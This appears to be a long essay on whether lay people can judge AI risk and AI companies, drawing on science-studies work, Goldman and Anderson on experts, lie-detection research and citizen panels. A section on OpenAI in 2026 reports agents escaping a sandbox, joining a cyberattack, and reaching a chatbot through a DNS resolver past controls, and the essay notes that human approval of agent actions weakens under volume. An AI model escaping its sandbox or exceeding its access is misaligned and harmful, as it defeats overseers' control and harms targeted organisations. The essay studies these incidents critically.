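| Does the experts' knowledge work? | The ban outlasted the three weeks they had predicted | Did its last model behave as its tests suggested? |
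| Do their claims take account of what others know? | They measured sheep without asking where they grazed | Do its claims about a classroom chatbot reflect what teachers have seen? |
| Does their practice take account of it? | They fenced in the sheep | Does it redesign a test when users say the test is unrealistic? |
| Do they express their knowledge in a recognisable form? | They spoke with certainty and treated all farms as alike | Does it give the same assurance for every use? |
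| Are they open to criticism? | They admitted no errors | Does it publish its mistakes? |
| Whom do they work for? | Scientists defended the ministry's decisions | Who pays the people who test its models? |
| What does past experience suggest? | The authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire | How did it treat people who complained before? |

People can ask these questions without understanding how an AI model works. The questions are mainly useful for judging institutions, and they aren't specific to any demographic group or occupation. Experts ask similar questions when they judge people outside their own field. But the answers depend on what a person has seen, and people who have had to deal with an institution will have seen more of it.

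The rules can also mislead people. Someone who judges by tone may doubt a scientist who sounds certain because the evidence is strong, or trust a company that has learned to sound humble. An old grievance can make people distrust a true claim.

### Contributing to a field and judging its specialists

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates rather than lay people. They were a small group whose knowledge was as specialised as that of any group of scientists. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The owners' right to a say would have passed to the financiers, but the farmers would still have had the expertise.

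Three of their concepts are useful here:

- **Contributory expertise** is enough skill to add to the work of a field. The farmers had this for hill farming.
- **Interactional expertise** is enough understanding to discuss a field with its specialists. The AIDS activists acquired this for medical research. The farmers lacked it, and Collins and Evans think that a go-between who had it could have helped them.
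- **Discrimination** is the ability to judge specialists by social cues. Does this person seem honest? Have they made unreliable claims before? Does the claim suit their interests too well?

Almost everyone has some discrimination. Collins and Evans give the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at about room temperature. Most people who follow the news know that scientists tried it and rejected it, although they couldn't check the physics. Martin Fleischmann, who helped found the field, knew far more and still believed in it. Some discrimination is local and comes from experience. The farmers had dealt with Sellafield for years, so they questioned its statements more than an outsider would.

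A panel chosen by lot will therefore have plenty of ordinary discrimination but include contributory expertise only by chance. Organisers who need that expertise should recruit by occupation, as with the nurse in the earlier example.

Collins and Evans say that with cars and personal computers, which much of the public uses, users' experience is part of what designers need to know. General-purpose chatbots are also widely used, so fifty randomly chosen adults may well know something useful about how people use them. They are much less likely to know anything useful about an AI system that runs a chemical plant.

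Two televised crashes in 1984 show that judging specialists is different from judging their work. Britain's electricity board drove a train into a flask used to carry nuclear waste, and the flask survived. Viewers couldn't tell that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, which could have made the crash more damaging if left in place. Even so, viewers seem to have found the chairman's assurances unconvincing. The same year, US agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to reduce fires. The plane caught fire, and the audience concluded that the fuel had failed, although specialists said that the fire was less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have escaped. People watching an AI company demonstrate a safeguard might similarly be good at judging the company's manner but bad at judging the test.

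### Objections to this division

Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, replies that Collins and Evans are wrong to start by asking who has the expertise to say what the risks are, because the public often disputes whether risk is the only issue. People may also object to a technology's purpose, or to having to depend on those who control it. Officials who treat every objection as a claim about risk will conclude that the objectors have misunderstood the science.

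Collins and Evans give the public a say on such matters, but they treat it as a political right, separate from expertise. Wynne replies that the two can't be separated so neatly, because experts often present their choice of question as part of the science. In AI, for example, a company that tests only whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions has already decided that emotional dependence on it matters less. Lay citizens could challenge that decision without any contributory expertise.

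A harder problem is that ordinary discernment can go badly wrong. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025) discusses the British revolt against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the 1990s. Some parents saw signs of autism in their children soon after vaccination and concluded that the vaccine had caused it. But epidemiologists found no detectable increase in autism in countries that had adopted the vaccine.

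Honest parents could be misled by coincidence. Suppose that 600,000 children are vaccinated in a year, that 1 percent of them will show their first signs of autism in the next two years, and that the vaccine has no effect. If those signs are spread evenly over the two years, 250 families will notice them within a month of the vaccination. The signs are real, but no family can tell from its own experience whether the vaccine caused them.

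The rule about whom an expert works for didn't protect the parents, because the financial interests of Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who promoted the link, came out only later. In a similar case involving AI, someone's brother might develop delusions after weeks of talking to a chatbot. The family would have found a possible harm that the developer should investigate, but to find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

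Discrimination is also limited in judging the chance of an AI catastrophe, because specialists have reached no consensus on it. The public could recognise that scientists had reached a consensus on cold fusion, but lay citizens can't settle the question of AI catastrophe by finding out what most specialists think.

Collins and colleagues also doubt that a demographically more diverse scientific profession would know more, except in unusual cases, although they support diversity as a matter of justice. One reason is that few scientists, perhaps a dozen, work on any one specialised problem. Even if a minority makes up 4 percent of the profession, a random group of twelve has a 61 percent chance of including no one from it. Women are an exception because they are half of the population.

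Collins and colleagues instead propose "virtual diversity", in which specialists learn enough from outside groups to bring those groups' knowledge into the scientific debate. Parthasarathy objects that specialists who act as translators in this way miss things. In Flint, Michigan, an outside expert on lead showed that river water was leaching lead from the pipes, and the city changed its supply. But Parthasarathy argues that because the expert focused on lead, he didn't appreciate other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues reply that a better translator would have dealt with all the complaints.

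That may be true, but it is hard to test because people can blame any failure on a bad translator. An AI company that asks teachers only about cheating will mostly hear about cheating. When nobody knows yet which harms to look for, it seems safer to include some of the affected people in the discussion.

### Does the analogy extend to AI catastrophe?

The farmers and the AIDS activists had direct experience of what they were talking about, and nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe. But the farmers faced an unfamiliar event too, and their useful knowledge was about the parts of it they already knew (sheep, grass and ministries) rather than about radioactivity.

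AI risks have familiar parts too. Suppose a company says that its AI agent can't do serious damage because an employee approves every action. If the agent makes 400 requests a day and each takes a minute to check properly, the employee has to concentrate for six hours and forty minutes without a break. People who have done this kind of work know that the 300th request gets less careful attention than the first. They can see that the safeguard is weaker than it sounds without having a theory of AI, and the same weakness could matter in a catastrophe.

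For other parts of AI risk, such as whether a model could hide its aims during a test, no job or illness gives much relevant experience. Lay citizens might still notice that a company is more confident than its record justifies. In Cumbria, the scientists applied what they knew about one kind of soil to another without checking that it still held. The farmers didn't know the chemistry of peat and couldn't have identified this error, but they did recognise the scientists' overconfidence. AI researchers could make the same mistake as the scientists if they assume that what works on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

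Both groups also got feedback. The farmers saw the ban continue past its three weeks, and the activists saw patients break the rules of trials. A panel that estimates the chance of human extinction gets no such feedback, no matter how its members were chosen.

### Noticing harms

People's sense of which harms matter follows demographic lines more closely than the other ways of judging do, though not always. The activists helped change the official definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women. Among the hill farmers, views differed by age even though they shared an occupation. Nisbet reports that some younger farmers, who had grown up with the testing, saw it as a necessary evil and thought their own losses were small compared with those of Ukrainians near Chernobyl.

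The nearest equivalent for AI is the finding by Saakyan and colleagues that some items were probably unsafe according to raters from only one group of countries. But they compared raters with each other and didn't check whether developers had already noticed the same problems.

A study would need the developers' list of harms, the public's additions, and a check on those additions to show that the public had found a harm developers missed. The check is easy when someone says an image insults their religion, because they know whether they feel insulted. It is much harder when someone says a chatbot made them ill. Lay reports are therefore stronger evidence of what people object to than of what AI causes.

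| Candidate | Question it helps with | Who tends to hold it | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a system behaves in use | Technical, when safety depends on what people do; some short-term predictions | Mostly occupational; also patients and other users, including much of the public for chatbots | Strong in two cases outside AI; indirect for AI |
| How institutions treat people with little power | Institutional | People who have dealt with the institution; follows class or race only where these affect who has to | Moderate; the farmers were partly right about the authorities |
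| Rules for judging people and organisations from conduct | Institutional | Almost everyone; neither demographic nor occupational | Strong that people use them; mixed on whether they work |
| Which harms matter | Evaluative, including which harms to test for | Partly demographic, especially by culture and religion; partly occupational | Moderate for offensive content; weak for catastrophe |

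## Can lay people tell which AI companies deserve trust?

Most people can't check whether an AI company's safeguards work. They may still be able to tell whether the company is careful and honest, much as the Cumbrian farmers judged government scientists without understanding the chemistry of peat. Philosophers have tried to work out which clues a layperson can reasonably rely on when judging experts.

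### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't become an expert in time to settle the matter. The novice can look at five things:

1. how well each expert argues against the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. how third parties rate their competence, including their qualifications
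4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice may not know whether an expert's reply to an objection is correct, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts the first expert's replies as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

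Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. Suppose you think there's a 50 percent chance that an AI company tests its models carelessly. A former employee says it does, and you think she is three times as likely to say this if it's true as if it's false. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent. If a second, equally reliable former employee reaches the same view from separate experience, the odds rise to 9:1, or 90 percent.

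But if the second employee only repeats what the first one said, he is as likely to say it when it's false as when it's true. The odds stay at 3:1, even if fifty more people repeat it. Goldman shows that the odds also stay the same when someone agrees with the first witness only 40 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Another witness adds evidence only if they had some chance of noticing a mistake that the first one missed.

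As an example of how financial interests may bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded trials of more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who knows how rarely company-funded studies reach unfavourable conclusions learns little from a favourable one and much more from an unfavourable one.

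A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice than one person's financial interest. According to Goldman, such a bias can arise when a field leaves out certain viewpoints or exaggerates its results to attract funding. Asking more members of the field won't help in either case, so it is useful to hear from outsiders who don't share the bias, as the feminist empiricists argue.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's answers even if they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because some questions get easier with time. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether there is one. If the same person keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they know something about the subject.

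Safety promises can work the same way. Before a test, only a specialist can judge whether an AI model can get around its internet restrictions, but once it has done so and the company has reported it, lay people can know it too.

### Anderson's tests of honesty and accountability

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, sets out what someone with a high-school education and a web browser could check about a scientist. Expertise is the easiest to check, because qualifications, publications and prizes are public. Honesty is harder, but conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents are visible warning signs.

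Anderson's third test is whether people answer to others who know the subject. A scientist who refuses to share data for no good reason fails it, as does one who keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In her example, someone says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person repeats the claim. A layperson can see that this isn't an answer without knowing anything about whales. If the person had said that two of the fossils were really reptiles, the reply would at least have addressed the evidence, and a layperson would need help to find out that it was wrong.

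Anderson applies these tests to climate change and finds that lay people can find out which side the experts are on in a few minutes on Wikipedia. She advises lay people to suspend judgment where experts haven't reached a consensus. Experts haven't reached one on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so by that advice lay people should suspend judgment about it. But they can still ask whether a particular company tells the truth and responds to criticism, because the answers don't depend on that probability.

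Many Americans rejected the consensus on climate change even though they could have found the evidence for it with a short search. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social networks that divide along party lines, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings threaten their values. So people may be able to judge whom to trust but not do it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues for giving up on the problem as Goldman frames it. It agrees with him that novices who try to settle the technical question themselves are unlikely to succeed, because experts have too large an advantage from their training.

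AI companies also differ from the scientists that Goldman and Anderson had in mind because they make promises as well as technical claims. A company can sincerely mean to keep a promise and still break it, and expertise does little to prevent that.

### OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites.

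On 18 August, OpenAI announced new safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff would stop the run if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company was also keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite its main safety document.

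On 20 September, it happened again on a smaller scale. An agent working on a search task had access to a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said this "exposed a gap" in its controls. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

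Two days later, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had spent three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports both statements. Later in October, OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

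Here is what a layperson could take from each of these clues.

| Clue | What it supports | Why it might mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent got out a month after the new safeguards | OpenAI's controls were weaker than it thought | The safeguards may have stopped other escapes |
| OpenAI paused training twice | It will give up some time for safety | It was under heavy public pressure |
| It published a report on its own failure | It tells people some things that make it look bad | Outsiders might have found out anyway |
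| The lead author of its safety reports quit in protest | Somebody who saw the process thinks it is careless | Colleagues who saw the same process stayed |
| OpenAI said that it keeps improving | Almost nothing | A careless company would say this too |
| It cut off internet access during training | It changed its practice after the failures | The change came only after several incidents |

The reply and the admission show why interests matter. Nearly any company would say that it keeps improving its safety, so the reply should hardly change anyone's mind. A company has much less reason to announce that a model got past its controls, so the admission is more believable. It also makes OpenAI look more honest but less competent.

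Outside checks can help show how complete OpenAI's reports are. Kahn writes that in the same week as OpenAI's report, the research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't responded to Fortune's questions about the claim. If Transluce is right, OpenAI either failed to detect the attempt or knew about it and dishonestly left it out of the report. As with the farmers and the government scientists, the difference matters because better monitoring would fix only the first problem.

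Robinson's resignation is a good test of Goldman's point about numbers. It was widely reported, but many of the reports rest on the same essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), for instance, summarises a TechCrunch article about the essay, so someone who reads all three has heard from only one witness. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, is closer to a second witness. He quit in 2024, saying that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to the journalists Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Robinson had probably heard Leike's complaint, but he stayed for more than two years afterwards and could see for himself whether it was still true.

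If one employee in a thousand publicly quit over safety each year even at very careful companies, such a company with 5,000 employees would have a 99 percent chance of at least one of these resignations in a year. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless. Robinson's is more informative because far fewer people lead the writing of safety reports, and they are well placed to see how the company handles risk.

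Lay people can follow part of Robinson's argument without inside knowledge. He says that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". A method that learns from failures needs some failures to learn from. These matter little when a chatbot gets a recipe wrong, but they could be serious when it can attack a government website. Judging how bad the next failure could be does take expertise. OpenAI's short press statement doesn't answer the argument, so it does poorly on Anderson's third test. The company gave a better answer in November, when it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe and are standard in the nuclear industry.

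Track records can also mislead when companies report their own failures. Suppose company A has ten serious incidents in a year and reports nine, while company B has thirty and reports three. Someone who counts incidents in the news will think B is three times as safe as A, when in fact A is three times as safe as B. To compare the two companies correctly, people would need to know how hard each one looks for incidents and how many it doesn't report. Outside auditors could tell them, but only if the auditors have access to the company's internal information and don't depend on its goodwill for their next contract.

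Insiders' silence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure, and a company can have good reasons to punish leaks. But if staff fear for their jobs, the absence of complaints is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Who trusts AI companies now?

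In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about six in ten US adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center found nearly the same in 2024, when it also asked AI experts.

| Group | Year | Little or no confidence in companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US public | 2024 | 59% |
| AI experts | 2024 | 55% |
| Experts at universities | 2024 | 60% |
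| Experts at private companies | 2024 | 39% |
| Democrats | 2026 | 65% |
| Republicans | 2026 | 53% |

The public and the experts are only 4 points apart here, although they disagree enormously about whether AI will be good for the country. So the public's distrust of AI companies doesn't seem to be just a result of knowing less about AI. (Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, so a sample with more company employees would probably have shown more confidence.)

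Where experts work makes a bigger difference than political party. On a panel with equal numbers of university and company experts, employer would explain about 4.4 percent of the variance in whether they lack confidence, compared with about 1.5 percent for party on a panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

These figures don't show that employer and party matter more than demographics. Gender explained about 7 percent of the variance in the experts' optimism about AI, which is more than employer explains here, but the questions were different, so we can't compare the two directly. Still, employer may well matter as much as the demographic traits that organisers usually balance, and a panel balanced by gender and race could consist entirely of people whose salaries come from AI companies.

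There are three plausible reasons for the gap between university and company experts:

- Company experts have an interest in believing that their industry is responsible.
- They have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't.
- People who distrust AI companies don't go to work for them.

Goldman's rule about interests is a reason to discount the company experts, but his comparison with eyewitnesses is a reason to listen to whoever was in a position to see. Both are reasonable, and the survey doesn't settle which should take priority. Academic and company experts did have similar confidence in the *government's* ability to regulate AI, so the gap in their trust is specific to companies and can't be explained by academics distrusting everybody.

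The 39 percent work in private companies and still lack confidence in how such companies develop AI. Like OpenAI's admission, this view goes against their own interests. It would be more informative if we knew which companies they had in mind, since an engineer might trust her own employer but not its rivals.

Democrats and Republicans did not differ meaningfully on this question in 2024, but two years later they differed by 12 points. Both parties' supporters were watching the same companies, so perhaps they heard about different events, or perhaps they judged the same events by different values, as Anderson's account of climate change would suggest.

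Confidence in the government shifted even more. The share of Republicans who doubted that it could regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. A different party had taken the White House in between, so much of this shift probably reflects who was in power. If trust in companies is becoming partisan in the same way, a politically balanced panel would keep one party's supporters from deciding the answer, but it wouldn't make either party's supporters better at telling good companies from bad ones.

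### Distrusting the right companies

A survey that shows 60 percent distrust doesn't show whether that distrust is well placed. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point in a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, arguing that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than to increase trust in general.

Suppose six of ten AI companies will break an important safety promise. Anna distrusts exactly those six. Ben distrusts six companies chosen at random. Carla distrusts all ten.

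| | Companies distrusted | Companies judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 6 | 5.2 on average |
| Carla | 10 | 6 |

Anna and Ben distrust the same number of companies, but only Anna's trust depends on whether a company deserves it. Carla gets more right than Ben only because most companies in this example are untrustworthy. She can't help anyone choose between companies, and she gives them no reason to behave well, since she will distrust them whatever they do.

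Pew asked about US companies as a group, so we can't use its figures to tell Anna from Ben. A survey would have to ask about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the rest separately, and preferably ask for reasons too. Even then, people might rank the companies by how much they like the products, and some will judge xAI mostly by their opinion of Elon Musk. To find out whether a ranking shows good judgment, we need something to compare it with.

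### How accurate are lay people at similar tasks?

Researchers can't yet settle whether lay people can tell which AI companies deserve trust, because they have no known answer to check people's ratings against. The best evidence comes from other tasks where researchers know the answer.

People are bad at spotting liars. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who judged, without special aids, whether someone was lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They recognised 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

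Choosing better judges doesn't help much either. In a 2008 follow-up, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, Bond and DePaulo found that once they allowed for chance, people hardly varied in their ability to detect lies, but they did vary in how inclined they were to believe others. Some people are more suspicious than others without being better at suspecting the right people, which is again the difference between general and discriminating trust. Aamodt and Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) found that age, sex and education had almost no relationship with accuracy, and that police officers and judges did no better than students.

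A crowd can do better than its members if their errors are independent. If each of 101 people had a 54 percent chance of being right, the majority would then be right about 79 percent of the time. But the errors aren't independent, because some people seem honest whether or not they are telling the truth, as Bond and DePaulo also found. If an AI company's chief executive is one of them, most of a crowd will believe the executive's lies, however varied its members are.

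Lay people may judge trustworthiness better by discussing it than by pooling separate votes. In *Group discussion improves lie detection* (2015), Klein and Epley found that small groups who discussed a statement detected lies better than individuals did, and that combining individual votes didn't produce the same gain. This is encouraging for panels, but the groups judged short statements by strangers, not the safety record of a company with professional communications staff.

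People do much better when they can judge a source by more than its manner. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources, some mainstream, some highly partisan, and some that published blatantly false stories. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

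Supporters of both parties trusted mainstream sources far more than the other two kinds. Either group alone could tell them apart, so balance wasn't the main reason for the crowd's success. Democrats drew a sharper distinction, mostly because Republicans trusted the mainstream sources less. Adding Republicans therefore made the crowd fairer to both sides, but not obviously more accurate.

The crowd may also have relied on a shortcut that wouldn't work for AI companies. When Pennycook and Rand removed ratings from people who hadn't heard of a source, the crowd's judgments became much worse. Apparently people distrusted sources they didn't recognise, which is sensible for news because false stories often come from obscure websites. But an AI company can be famous because its chatbot is popular, and a little-known one may be careful.

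Predicting which scientific findings will hold up is closer to judging a technical claim. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a psychology PhD plain descriptions of 27 published findings. Other researchers had already repeated the studies, so the right answers were known. The predictions were correct 59 percent of the time when people saw only the descriptions, and 67 percent of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

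One piece of understandable information raised lay people's accuracy by 8 percentage points, nearly doubling their advantage over chance. Their skill was still modest, but the result suggests that the information a panel sees about a company could matter more than small differences in its membership. However, the findings in this study were about human behaviour, which everyone has some experience of. Intuition is less help in judging whether an AI model can escape its sandbox.

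| Task | Lay accuracy | What it suggests about mixing people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting lies | 54% | Age, sex and education make almost no difference |
| Rating news sources | 0.90 correlation with fact-checkers | Political balance prevents a tilt, but both parties can already tell good from bad |
| Predicting replications | 59%, or 67% with a summary of the evidence | Not the question this study set out to answer |

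### An answer key for AI companies

To measure how well lay people judge AI companies, researchers would need independent scores to compare those judgments with. A few audits come close to providing them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, such as having outsiders test their models. The average score was a little over half the maximum. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model.

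OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. A year or so later, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The audit measured what companies disclosed about eight particular promises, not whether they kept agents in a sandbox during training, so the attack doesn't show that the audit was wrong. But if we had used the audit to grade laypeople's judgments, someone who distrusted OpenAI in 2025 would have been marked down for it. Similarly, a company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, which reflects its openness rather than its security.

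Lay people's judgments of AI companies would be best checked against promises with a deadline and a visible result. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Only some did, and anyone could check on their websites. Other promises are harder to check from outside. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had never done so, but the report relied on anonymous sources because outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI was using its chips.

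Researchers could run a proper test if they had enough promises like the Seoul one. They would show people what a company had said and done up to some date, ask whether it would keep its next promise, and later check the answers against what the company did. They could then compare the accuracy of panels that differed in gender, race, politics or occupation.

A person who is right 59 percent of the time would have to judge about 120 promises before we could be fairly sure that they weren't just lucky. If a demographically mixed panel were 2 percentage points more accurate than a uniform one, and the two panels' errors were unrelated, we would need nearly 5,000 promises to show it. AI companies haven't made that many promises whose outcomes can be checked, so researchers will have to look for such small effects in tasks like rating news and predicting whether studies will replicate, where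 new questions are easy to produce.

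## Should a panel be chosen by demographics or by how people think?

Nobody has yet run a test like that, so anyone setting up a panel on AI risk has to choose its members on other grounds. One popular method is sortition, or drawing members by lot. Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, argues that it is the best way to get varied thinking into a group that can't include everyone. She takes from the Hong-Page model the claim that varied thinking helps a group solve problems, and adds that a random sample reproduces the population's variety on a small scale. She calls her argument "purely a priori", so we can't conclude much from it about real panels without evidence.

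Landemore argues against giving extra seats to people who think unusually, because nobody knows in advance which unusual ways of thinking an assembly will need. An assembly that sits for years might face a war, a financial crisis and an environmental disaster. If organisers filled it with economists to prepare for the financial crisis, its members might know too little about the problems of poor single mothers.

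She doubts demographic quotas for the same reason. The useful difference may come from women on some problems, but from animal lovers or librarians on others. She calls quotas an "extremely clumsy" way to add cognitive diversity, though she says they might be "better than nothing" when people can turn down an invitation.

But the people choosing a panel on AI risk usually know its question in advance. Landemore accepts that if we could predict the questions, we should generally oversample unusual perspectives. At a 2001 event in Australia about the fate of Aboriginal people, she notes, the organisers gave Aboriginal people more than their share of places. She treats this as an exception, because a normal legislature doesn't know its topics in advance. A panel that has to decide whether one AI company will keep its promises looks more like the Australian event than like a legislature.

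Even so, people can know the question without knowing what will help answer it. In one of Landemore's examples, residents of Wooster Square in New Haven wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. They got a police car posted nearby, but the muggings continued whenever it was away. Somebody suggested lights, but a city technician explained that high-voltage equipment under the bridge would make them difficult to install. Somebody else suggested solar lamps. The city's accountant said they were too expensive, and another participant suggested using federal stimulus money. The city put up three lamps, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

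Nobody could have planned that discussion, but the participants weren't drawn by lot, and the technician and the accountant contributed what they knew from their jobs. The story supports inviting people with relevant jobs at least as much as it supports holding a lottery.

### What a lottery can miss

A lottery can only reproduce the variety of thinking that already exists in the population. In *Democracy as the rule of a small many*, Kelly (2014) imagines a population where every possible way of thinking exists but 99.99 percent of people share the same one. A random panel would almost certainly think alike. Kelly considers this a real danger in large countries, because parties and the media spread a few ways of framing each issue. For example, if most people have heard AI discussed only as a race with China, forty randomly chosen people may all begin by thinking of it that way.

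A lottery can work even if ways of thinking are not fairly evenly spread, contrary to Kelly's conclusion. The table shows how likely a random panel of 40 is to include at least one person with a given way of thinking.

| Share of the population who think this way | Chance that the panel includes one of them |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 99% |

A lottery will therefore usually select someone with a way of thinking that one person in twenty has, but will usually miss a way of thinking that only one in a hundred has. How common useful ways of thinking are is an empirical question that Kelly's argument about framing doesn't settle.

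Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, questions whether randomly chosen citizens have any special knowledge to contribute. Lever is answering the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who wants such citizens to replace elected legislators. Landemore assumes less about citizens than Guerrero does, only that they are reasonably competent and think differently from each other. Lever also accepts that experience can make people more aware of their institutions' strengths and weaknesses, and a panel judging an AI company could use that kind of knowledge.

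The more damaging objection is that most people decline to join a panel. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically only 2 to 5 percent of those invited are willing to take part. Lever points out that those who accept may resemble each other, perhaps because they are unusually self-confident. Politics can also affect who takes part. A case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, reports that Remain voters were slightly more likely than Leave voters to accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly on Brexit. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* (2024) found significantly fewer Conservatives than expected in a climate assembly in Herefordshire.

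A panel on AI companies may end up with too few people who distrust institutions, because they may be less willing to take part. Suppose that a fifth of the public deeply distrusts all large institutions, and that 2 percent of them accept the invitation, compared with 6 percent of everybody else. If the organisers send 30,000 letters, they get 120 distrustful volunteers and 1,440 others. A lottery among the volunteers then gives distrustful people about 3 of the 40 seats, when their share of the population would give them 8. If men and women are equally distrustful, a gender quota would not correct this.

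Flanigan and colleagues propose correcting for this by giving each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to how likely they were to volunteer. In this example, each distrustful volunteer would get three times the chance of the others, and the group would get its 8 seats. The organisers have to estimate who tends to volunteer by comparing the volunteers with a survey of the whole population, so they can't correct for distrust unless they have asked about it.

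### Quotas on what people think

Climate Assembly UK chose its members by opinion as well as demographics. Six House of Commons committees set it up to discuss how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. It sent out 30,000 letters, a fifth of them to addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to respond, and received 1,748 positive replies. A computer then picked 110 people at random, subject to quotas on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and how concerned they were about climate change. The question about concern came from a national poll, so the organisers knew how the whole population had answered.

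| Concern about climate change | UK population | Proportional share of 108 seats | Members who attended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 55.9 | 53 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 35.9 | 35 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.0 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.5 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1 |

Only 3 of Climate Assembly UK's 108 members were "not at all concerned" about climate change, when a proportional share would have been 5 or 6. But the assembly gave the two least concerned groups about three extra seats between them, in case of absences and dropouts. One member had expected a room full of passionate campaigners and was surprised to meet people who denied that climate change was real.

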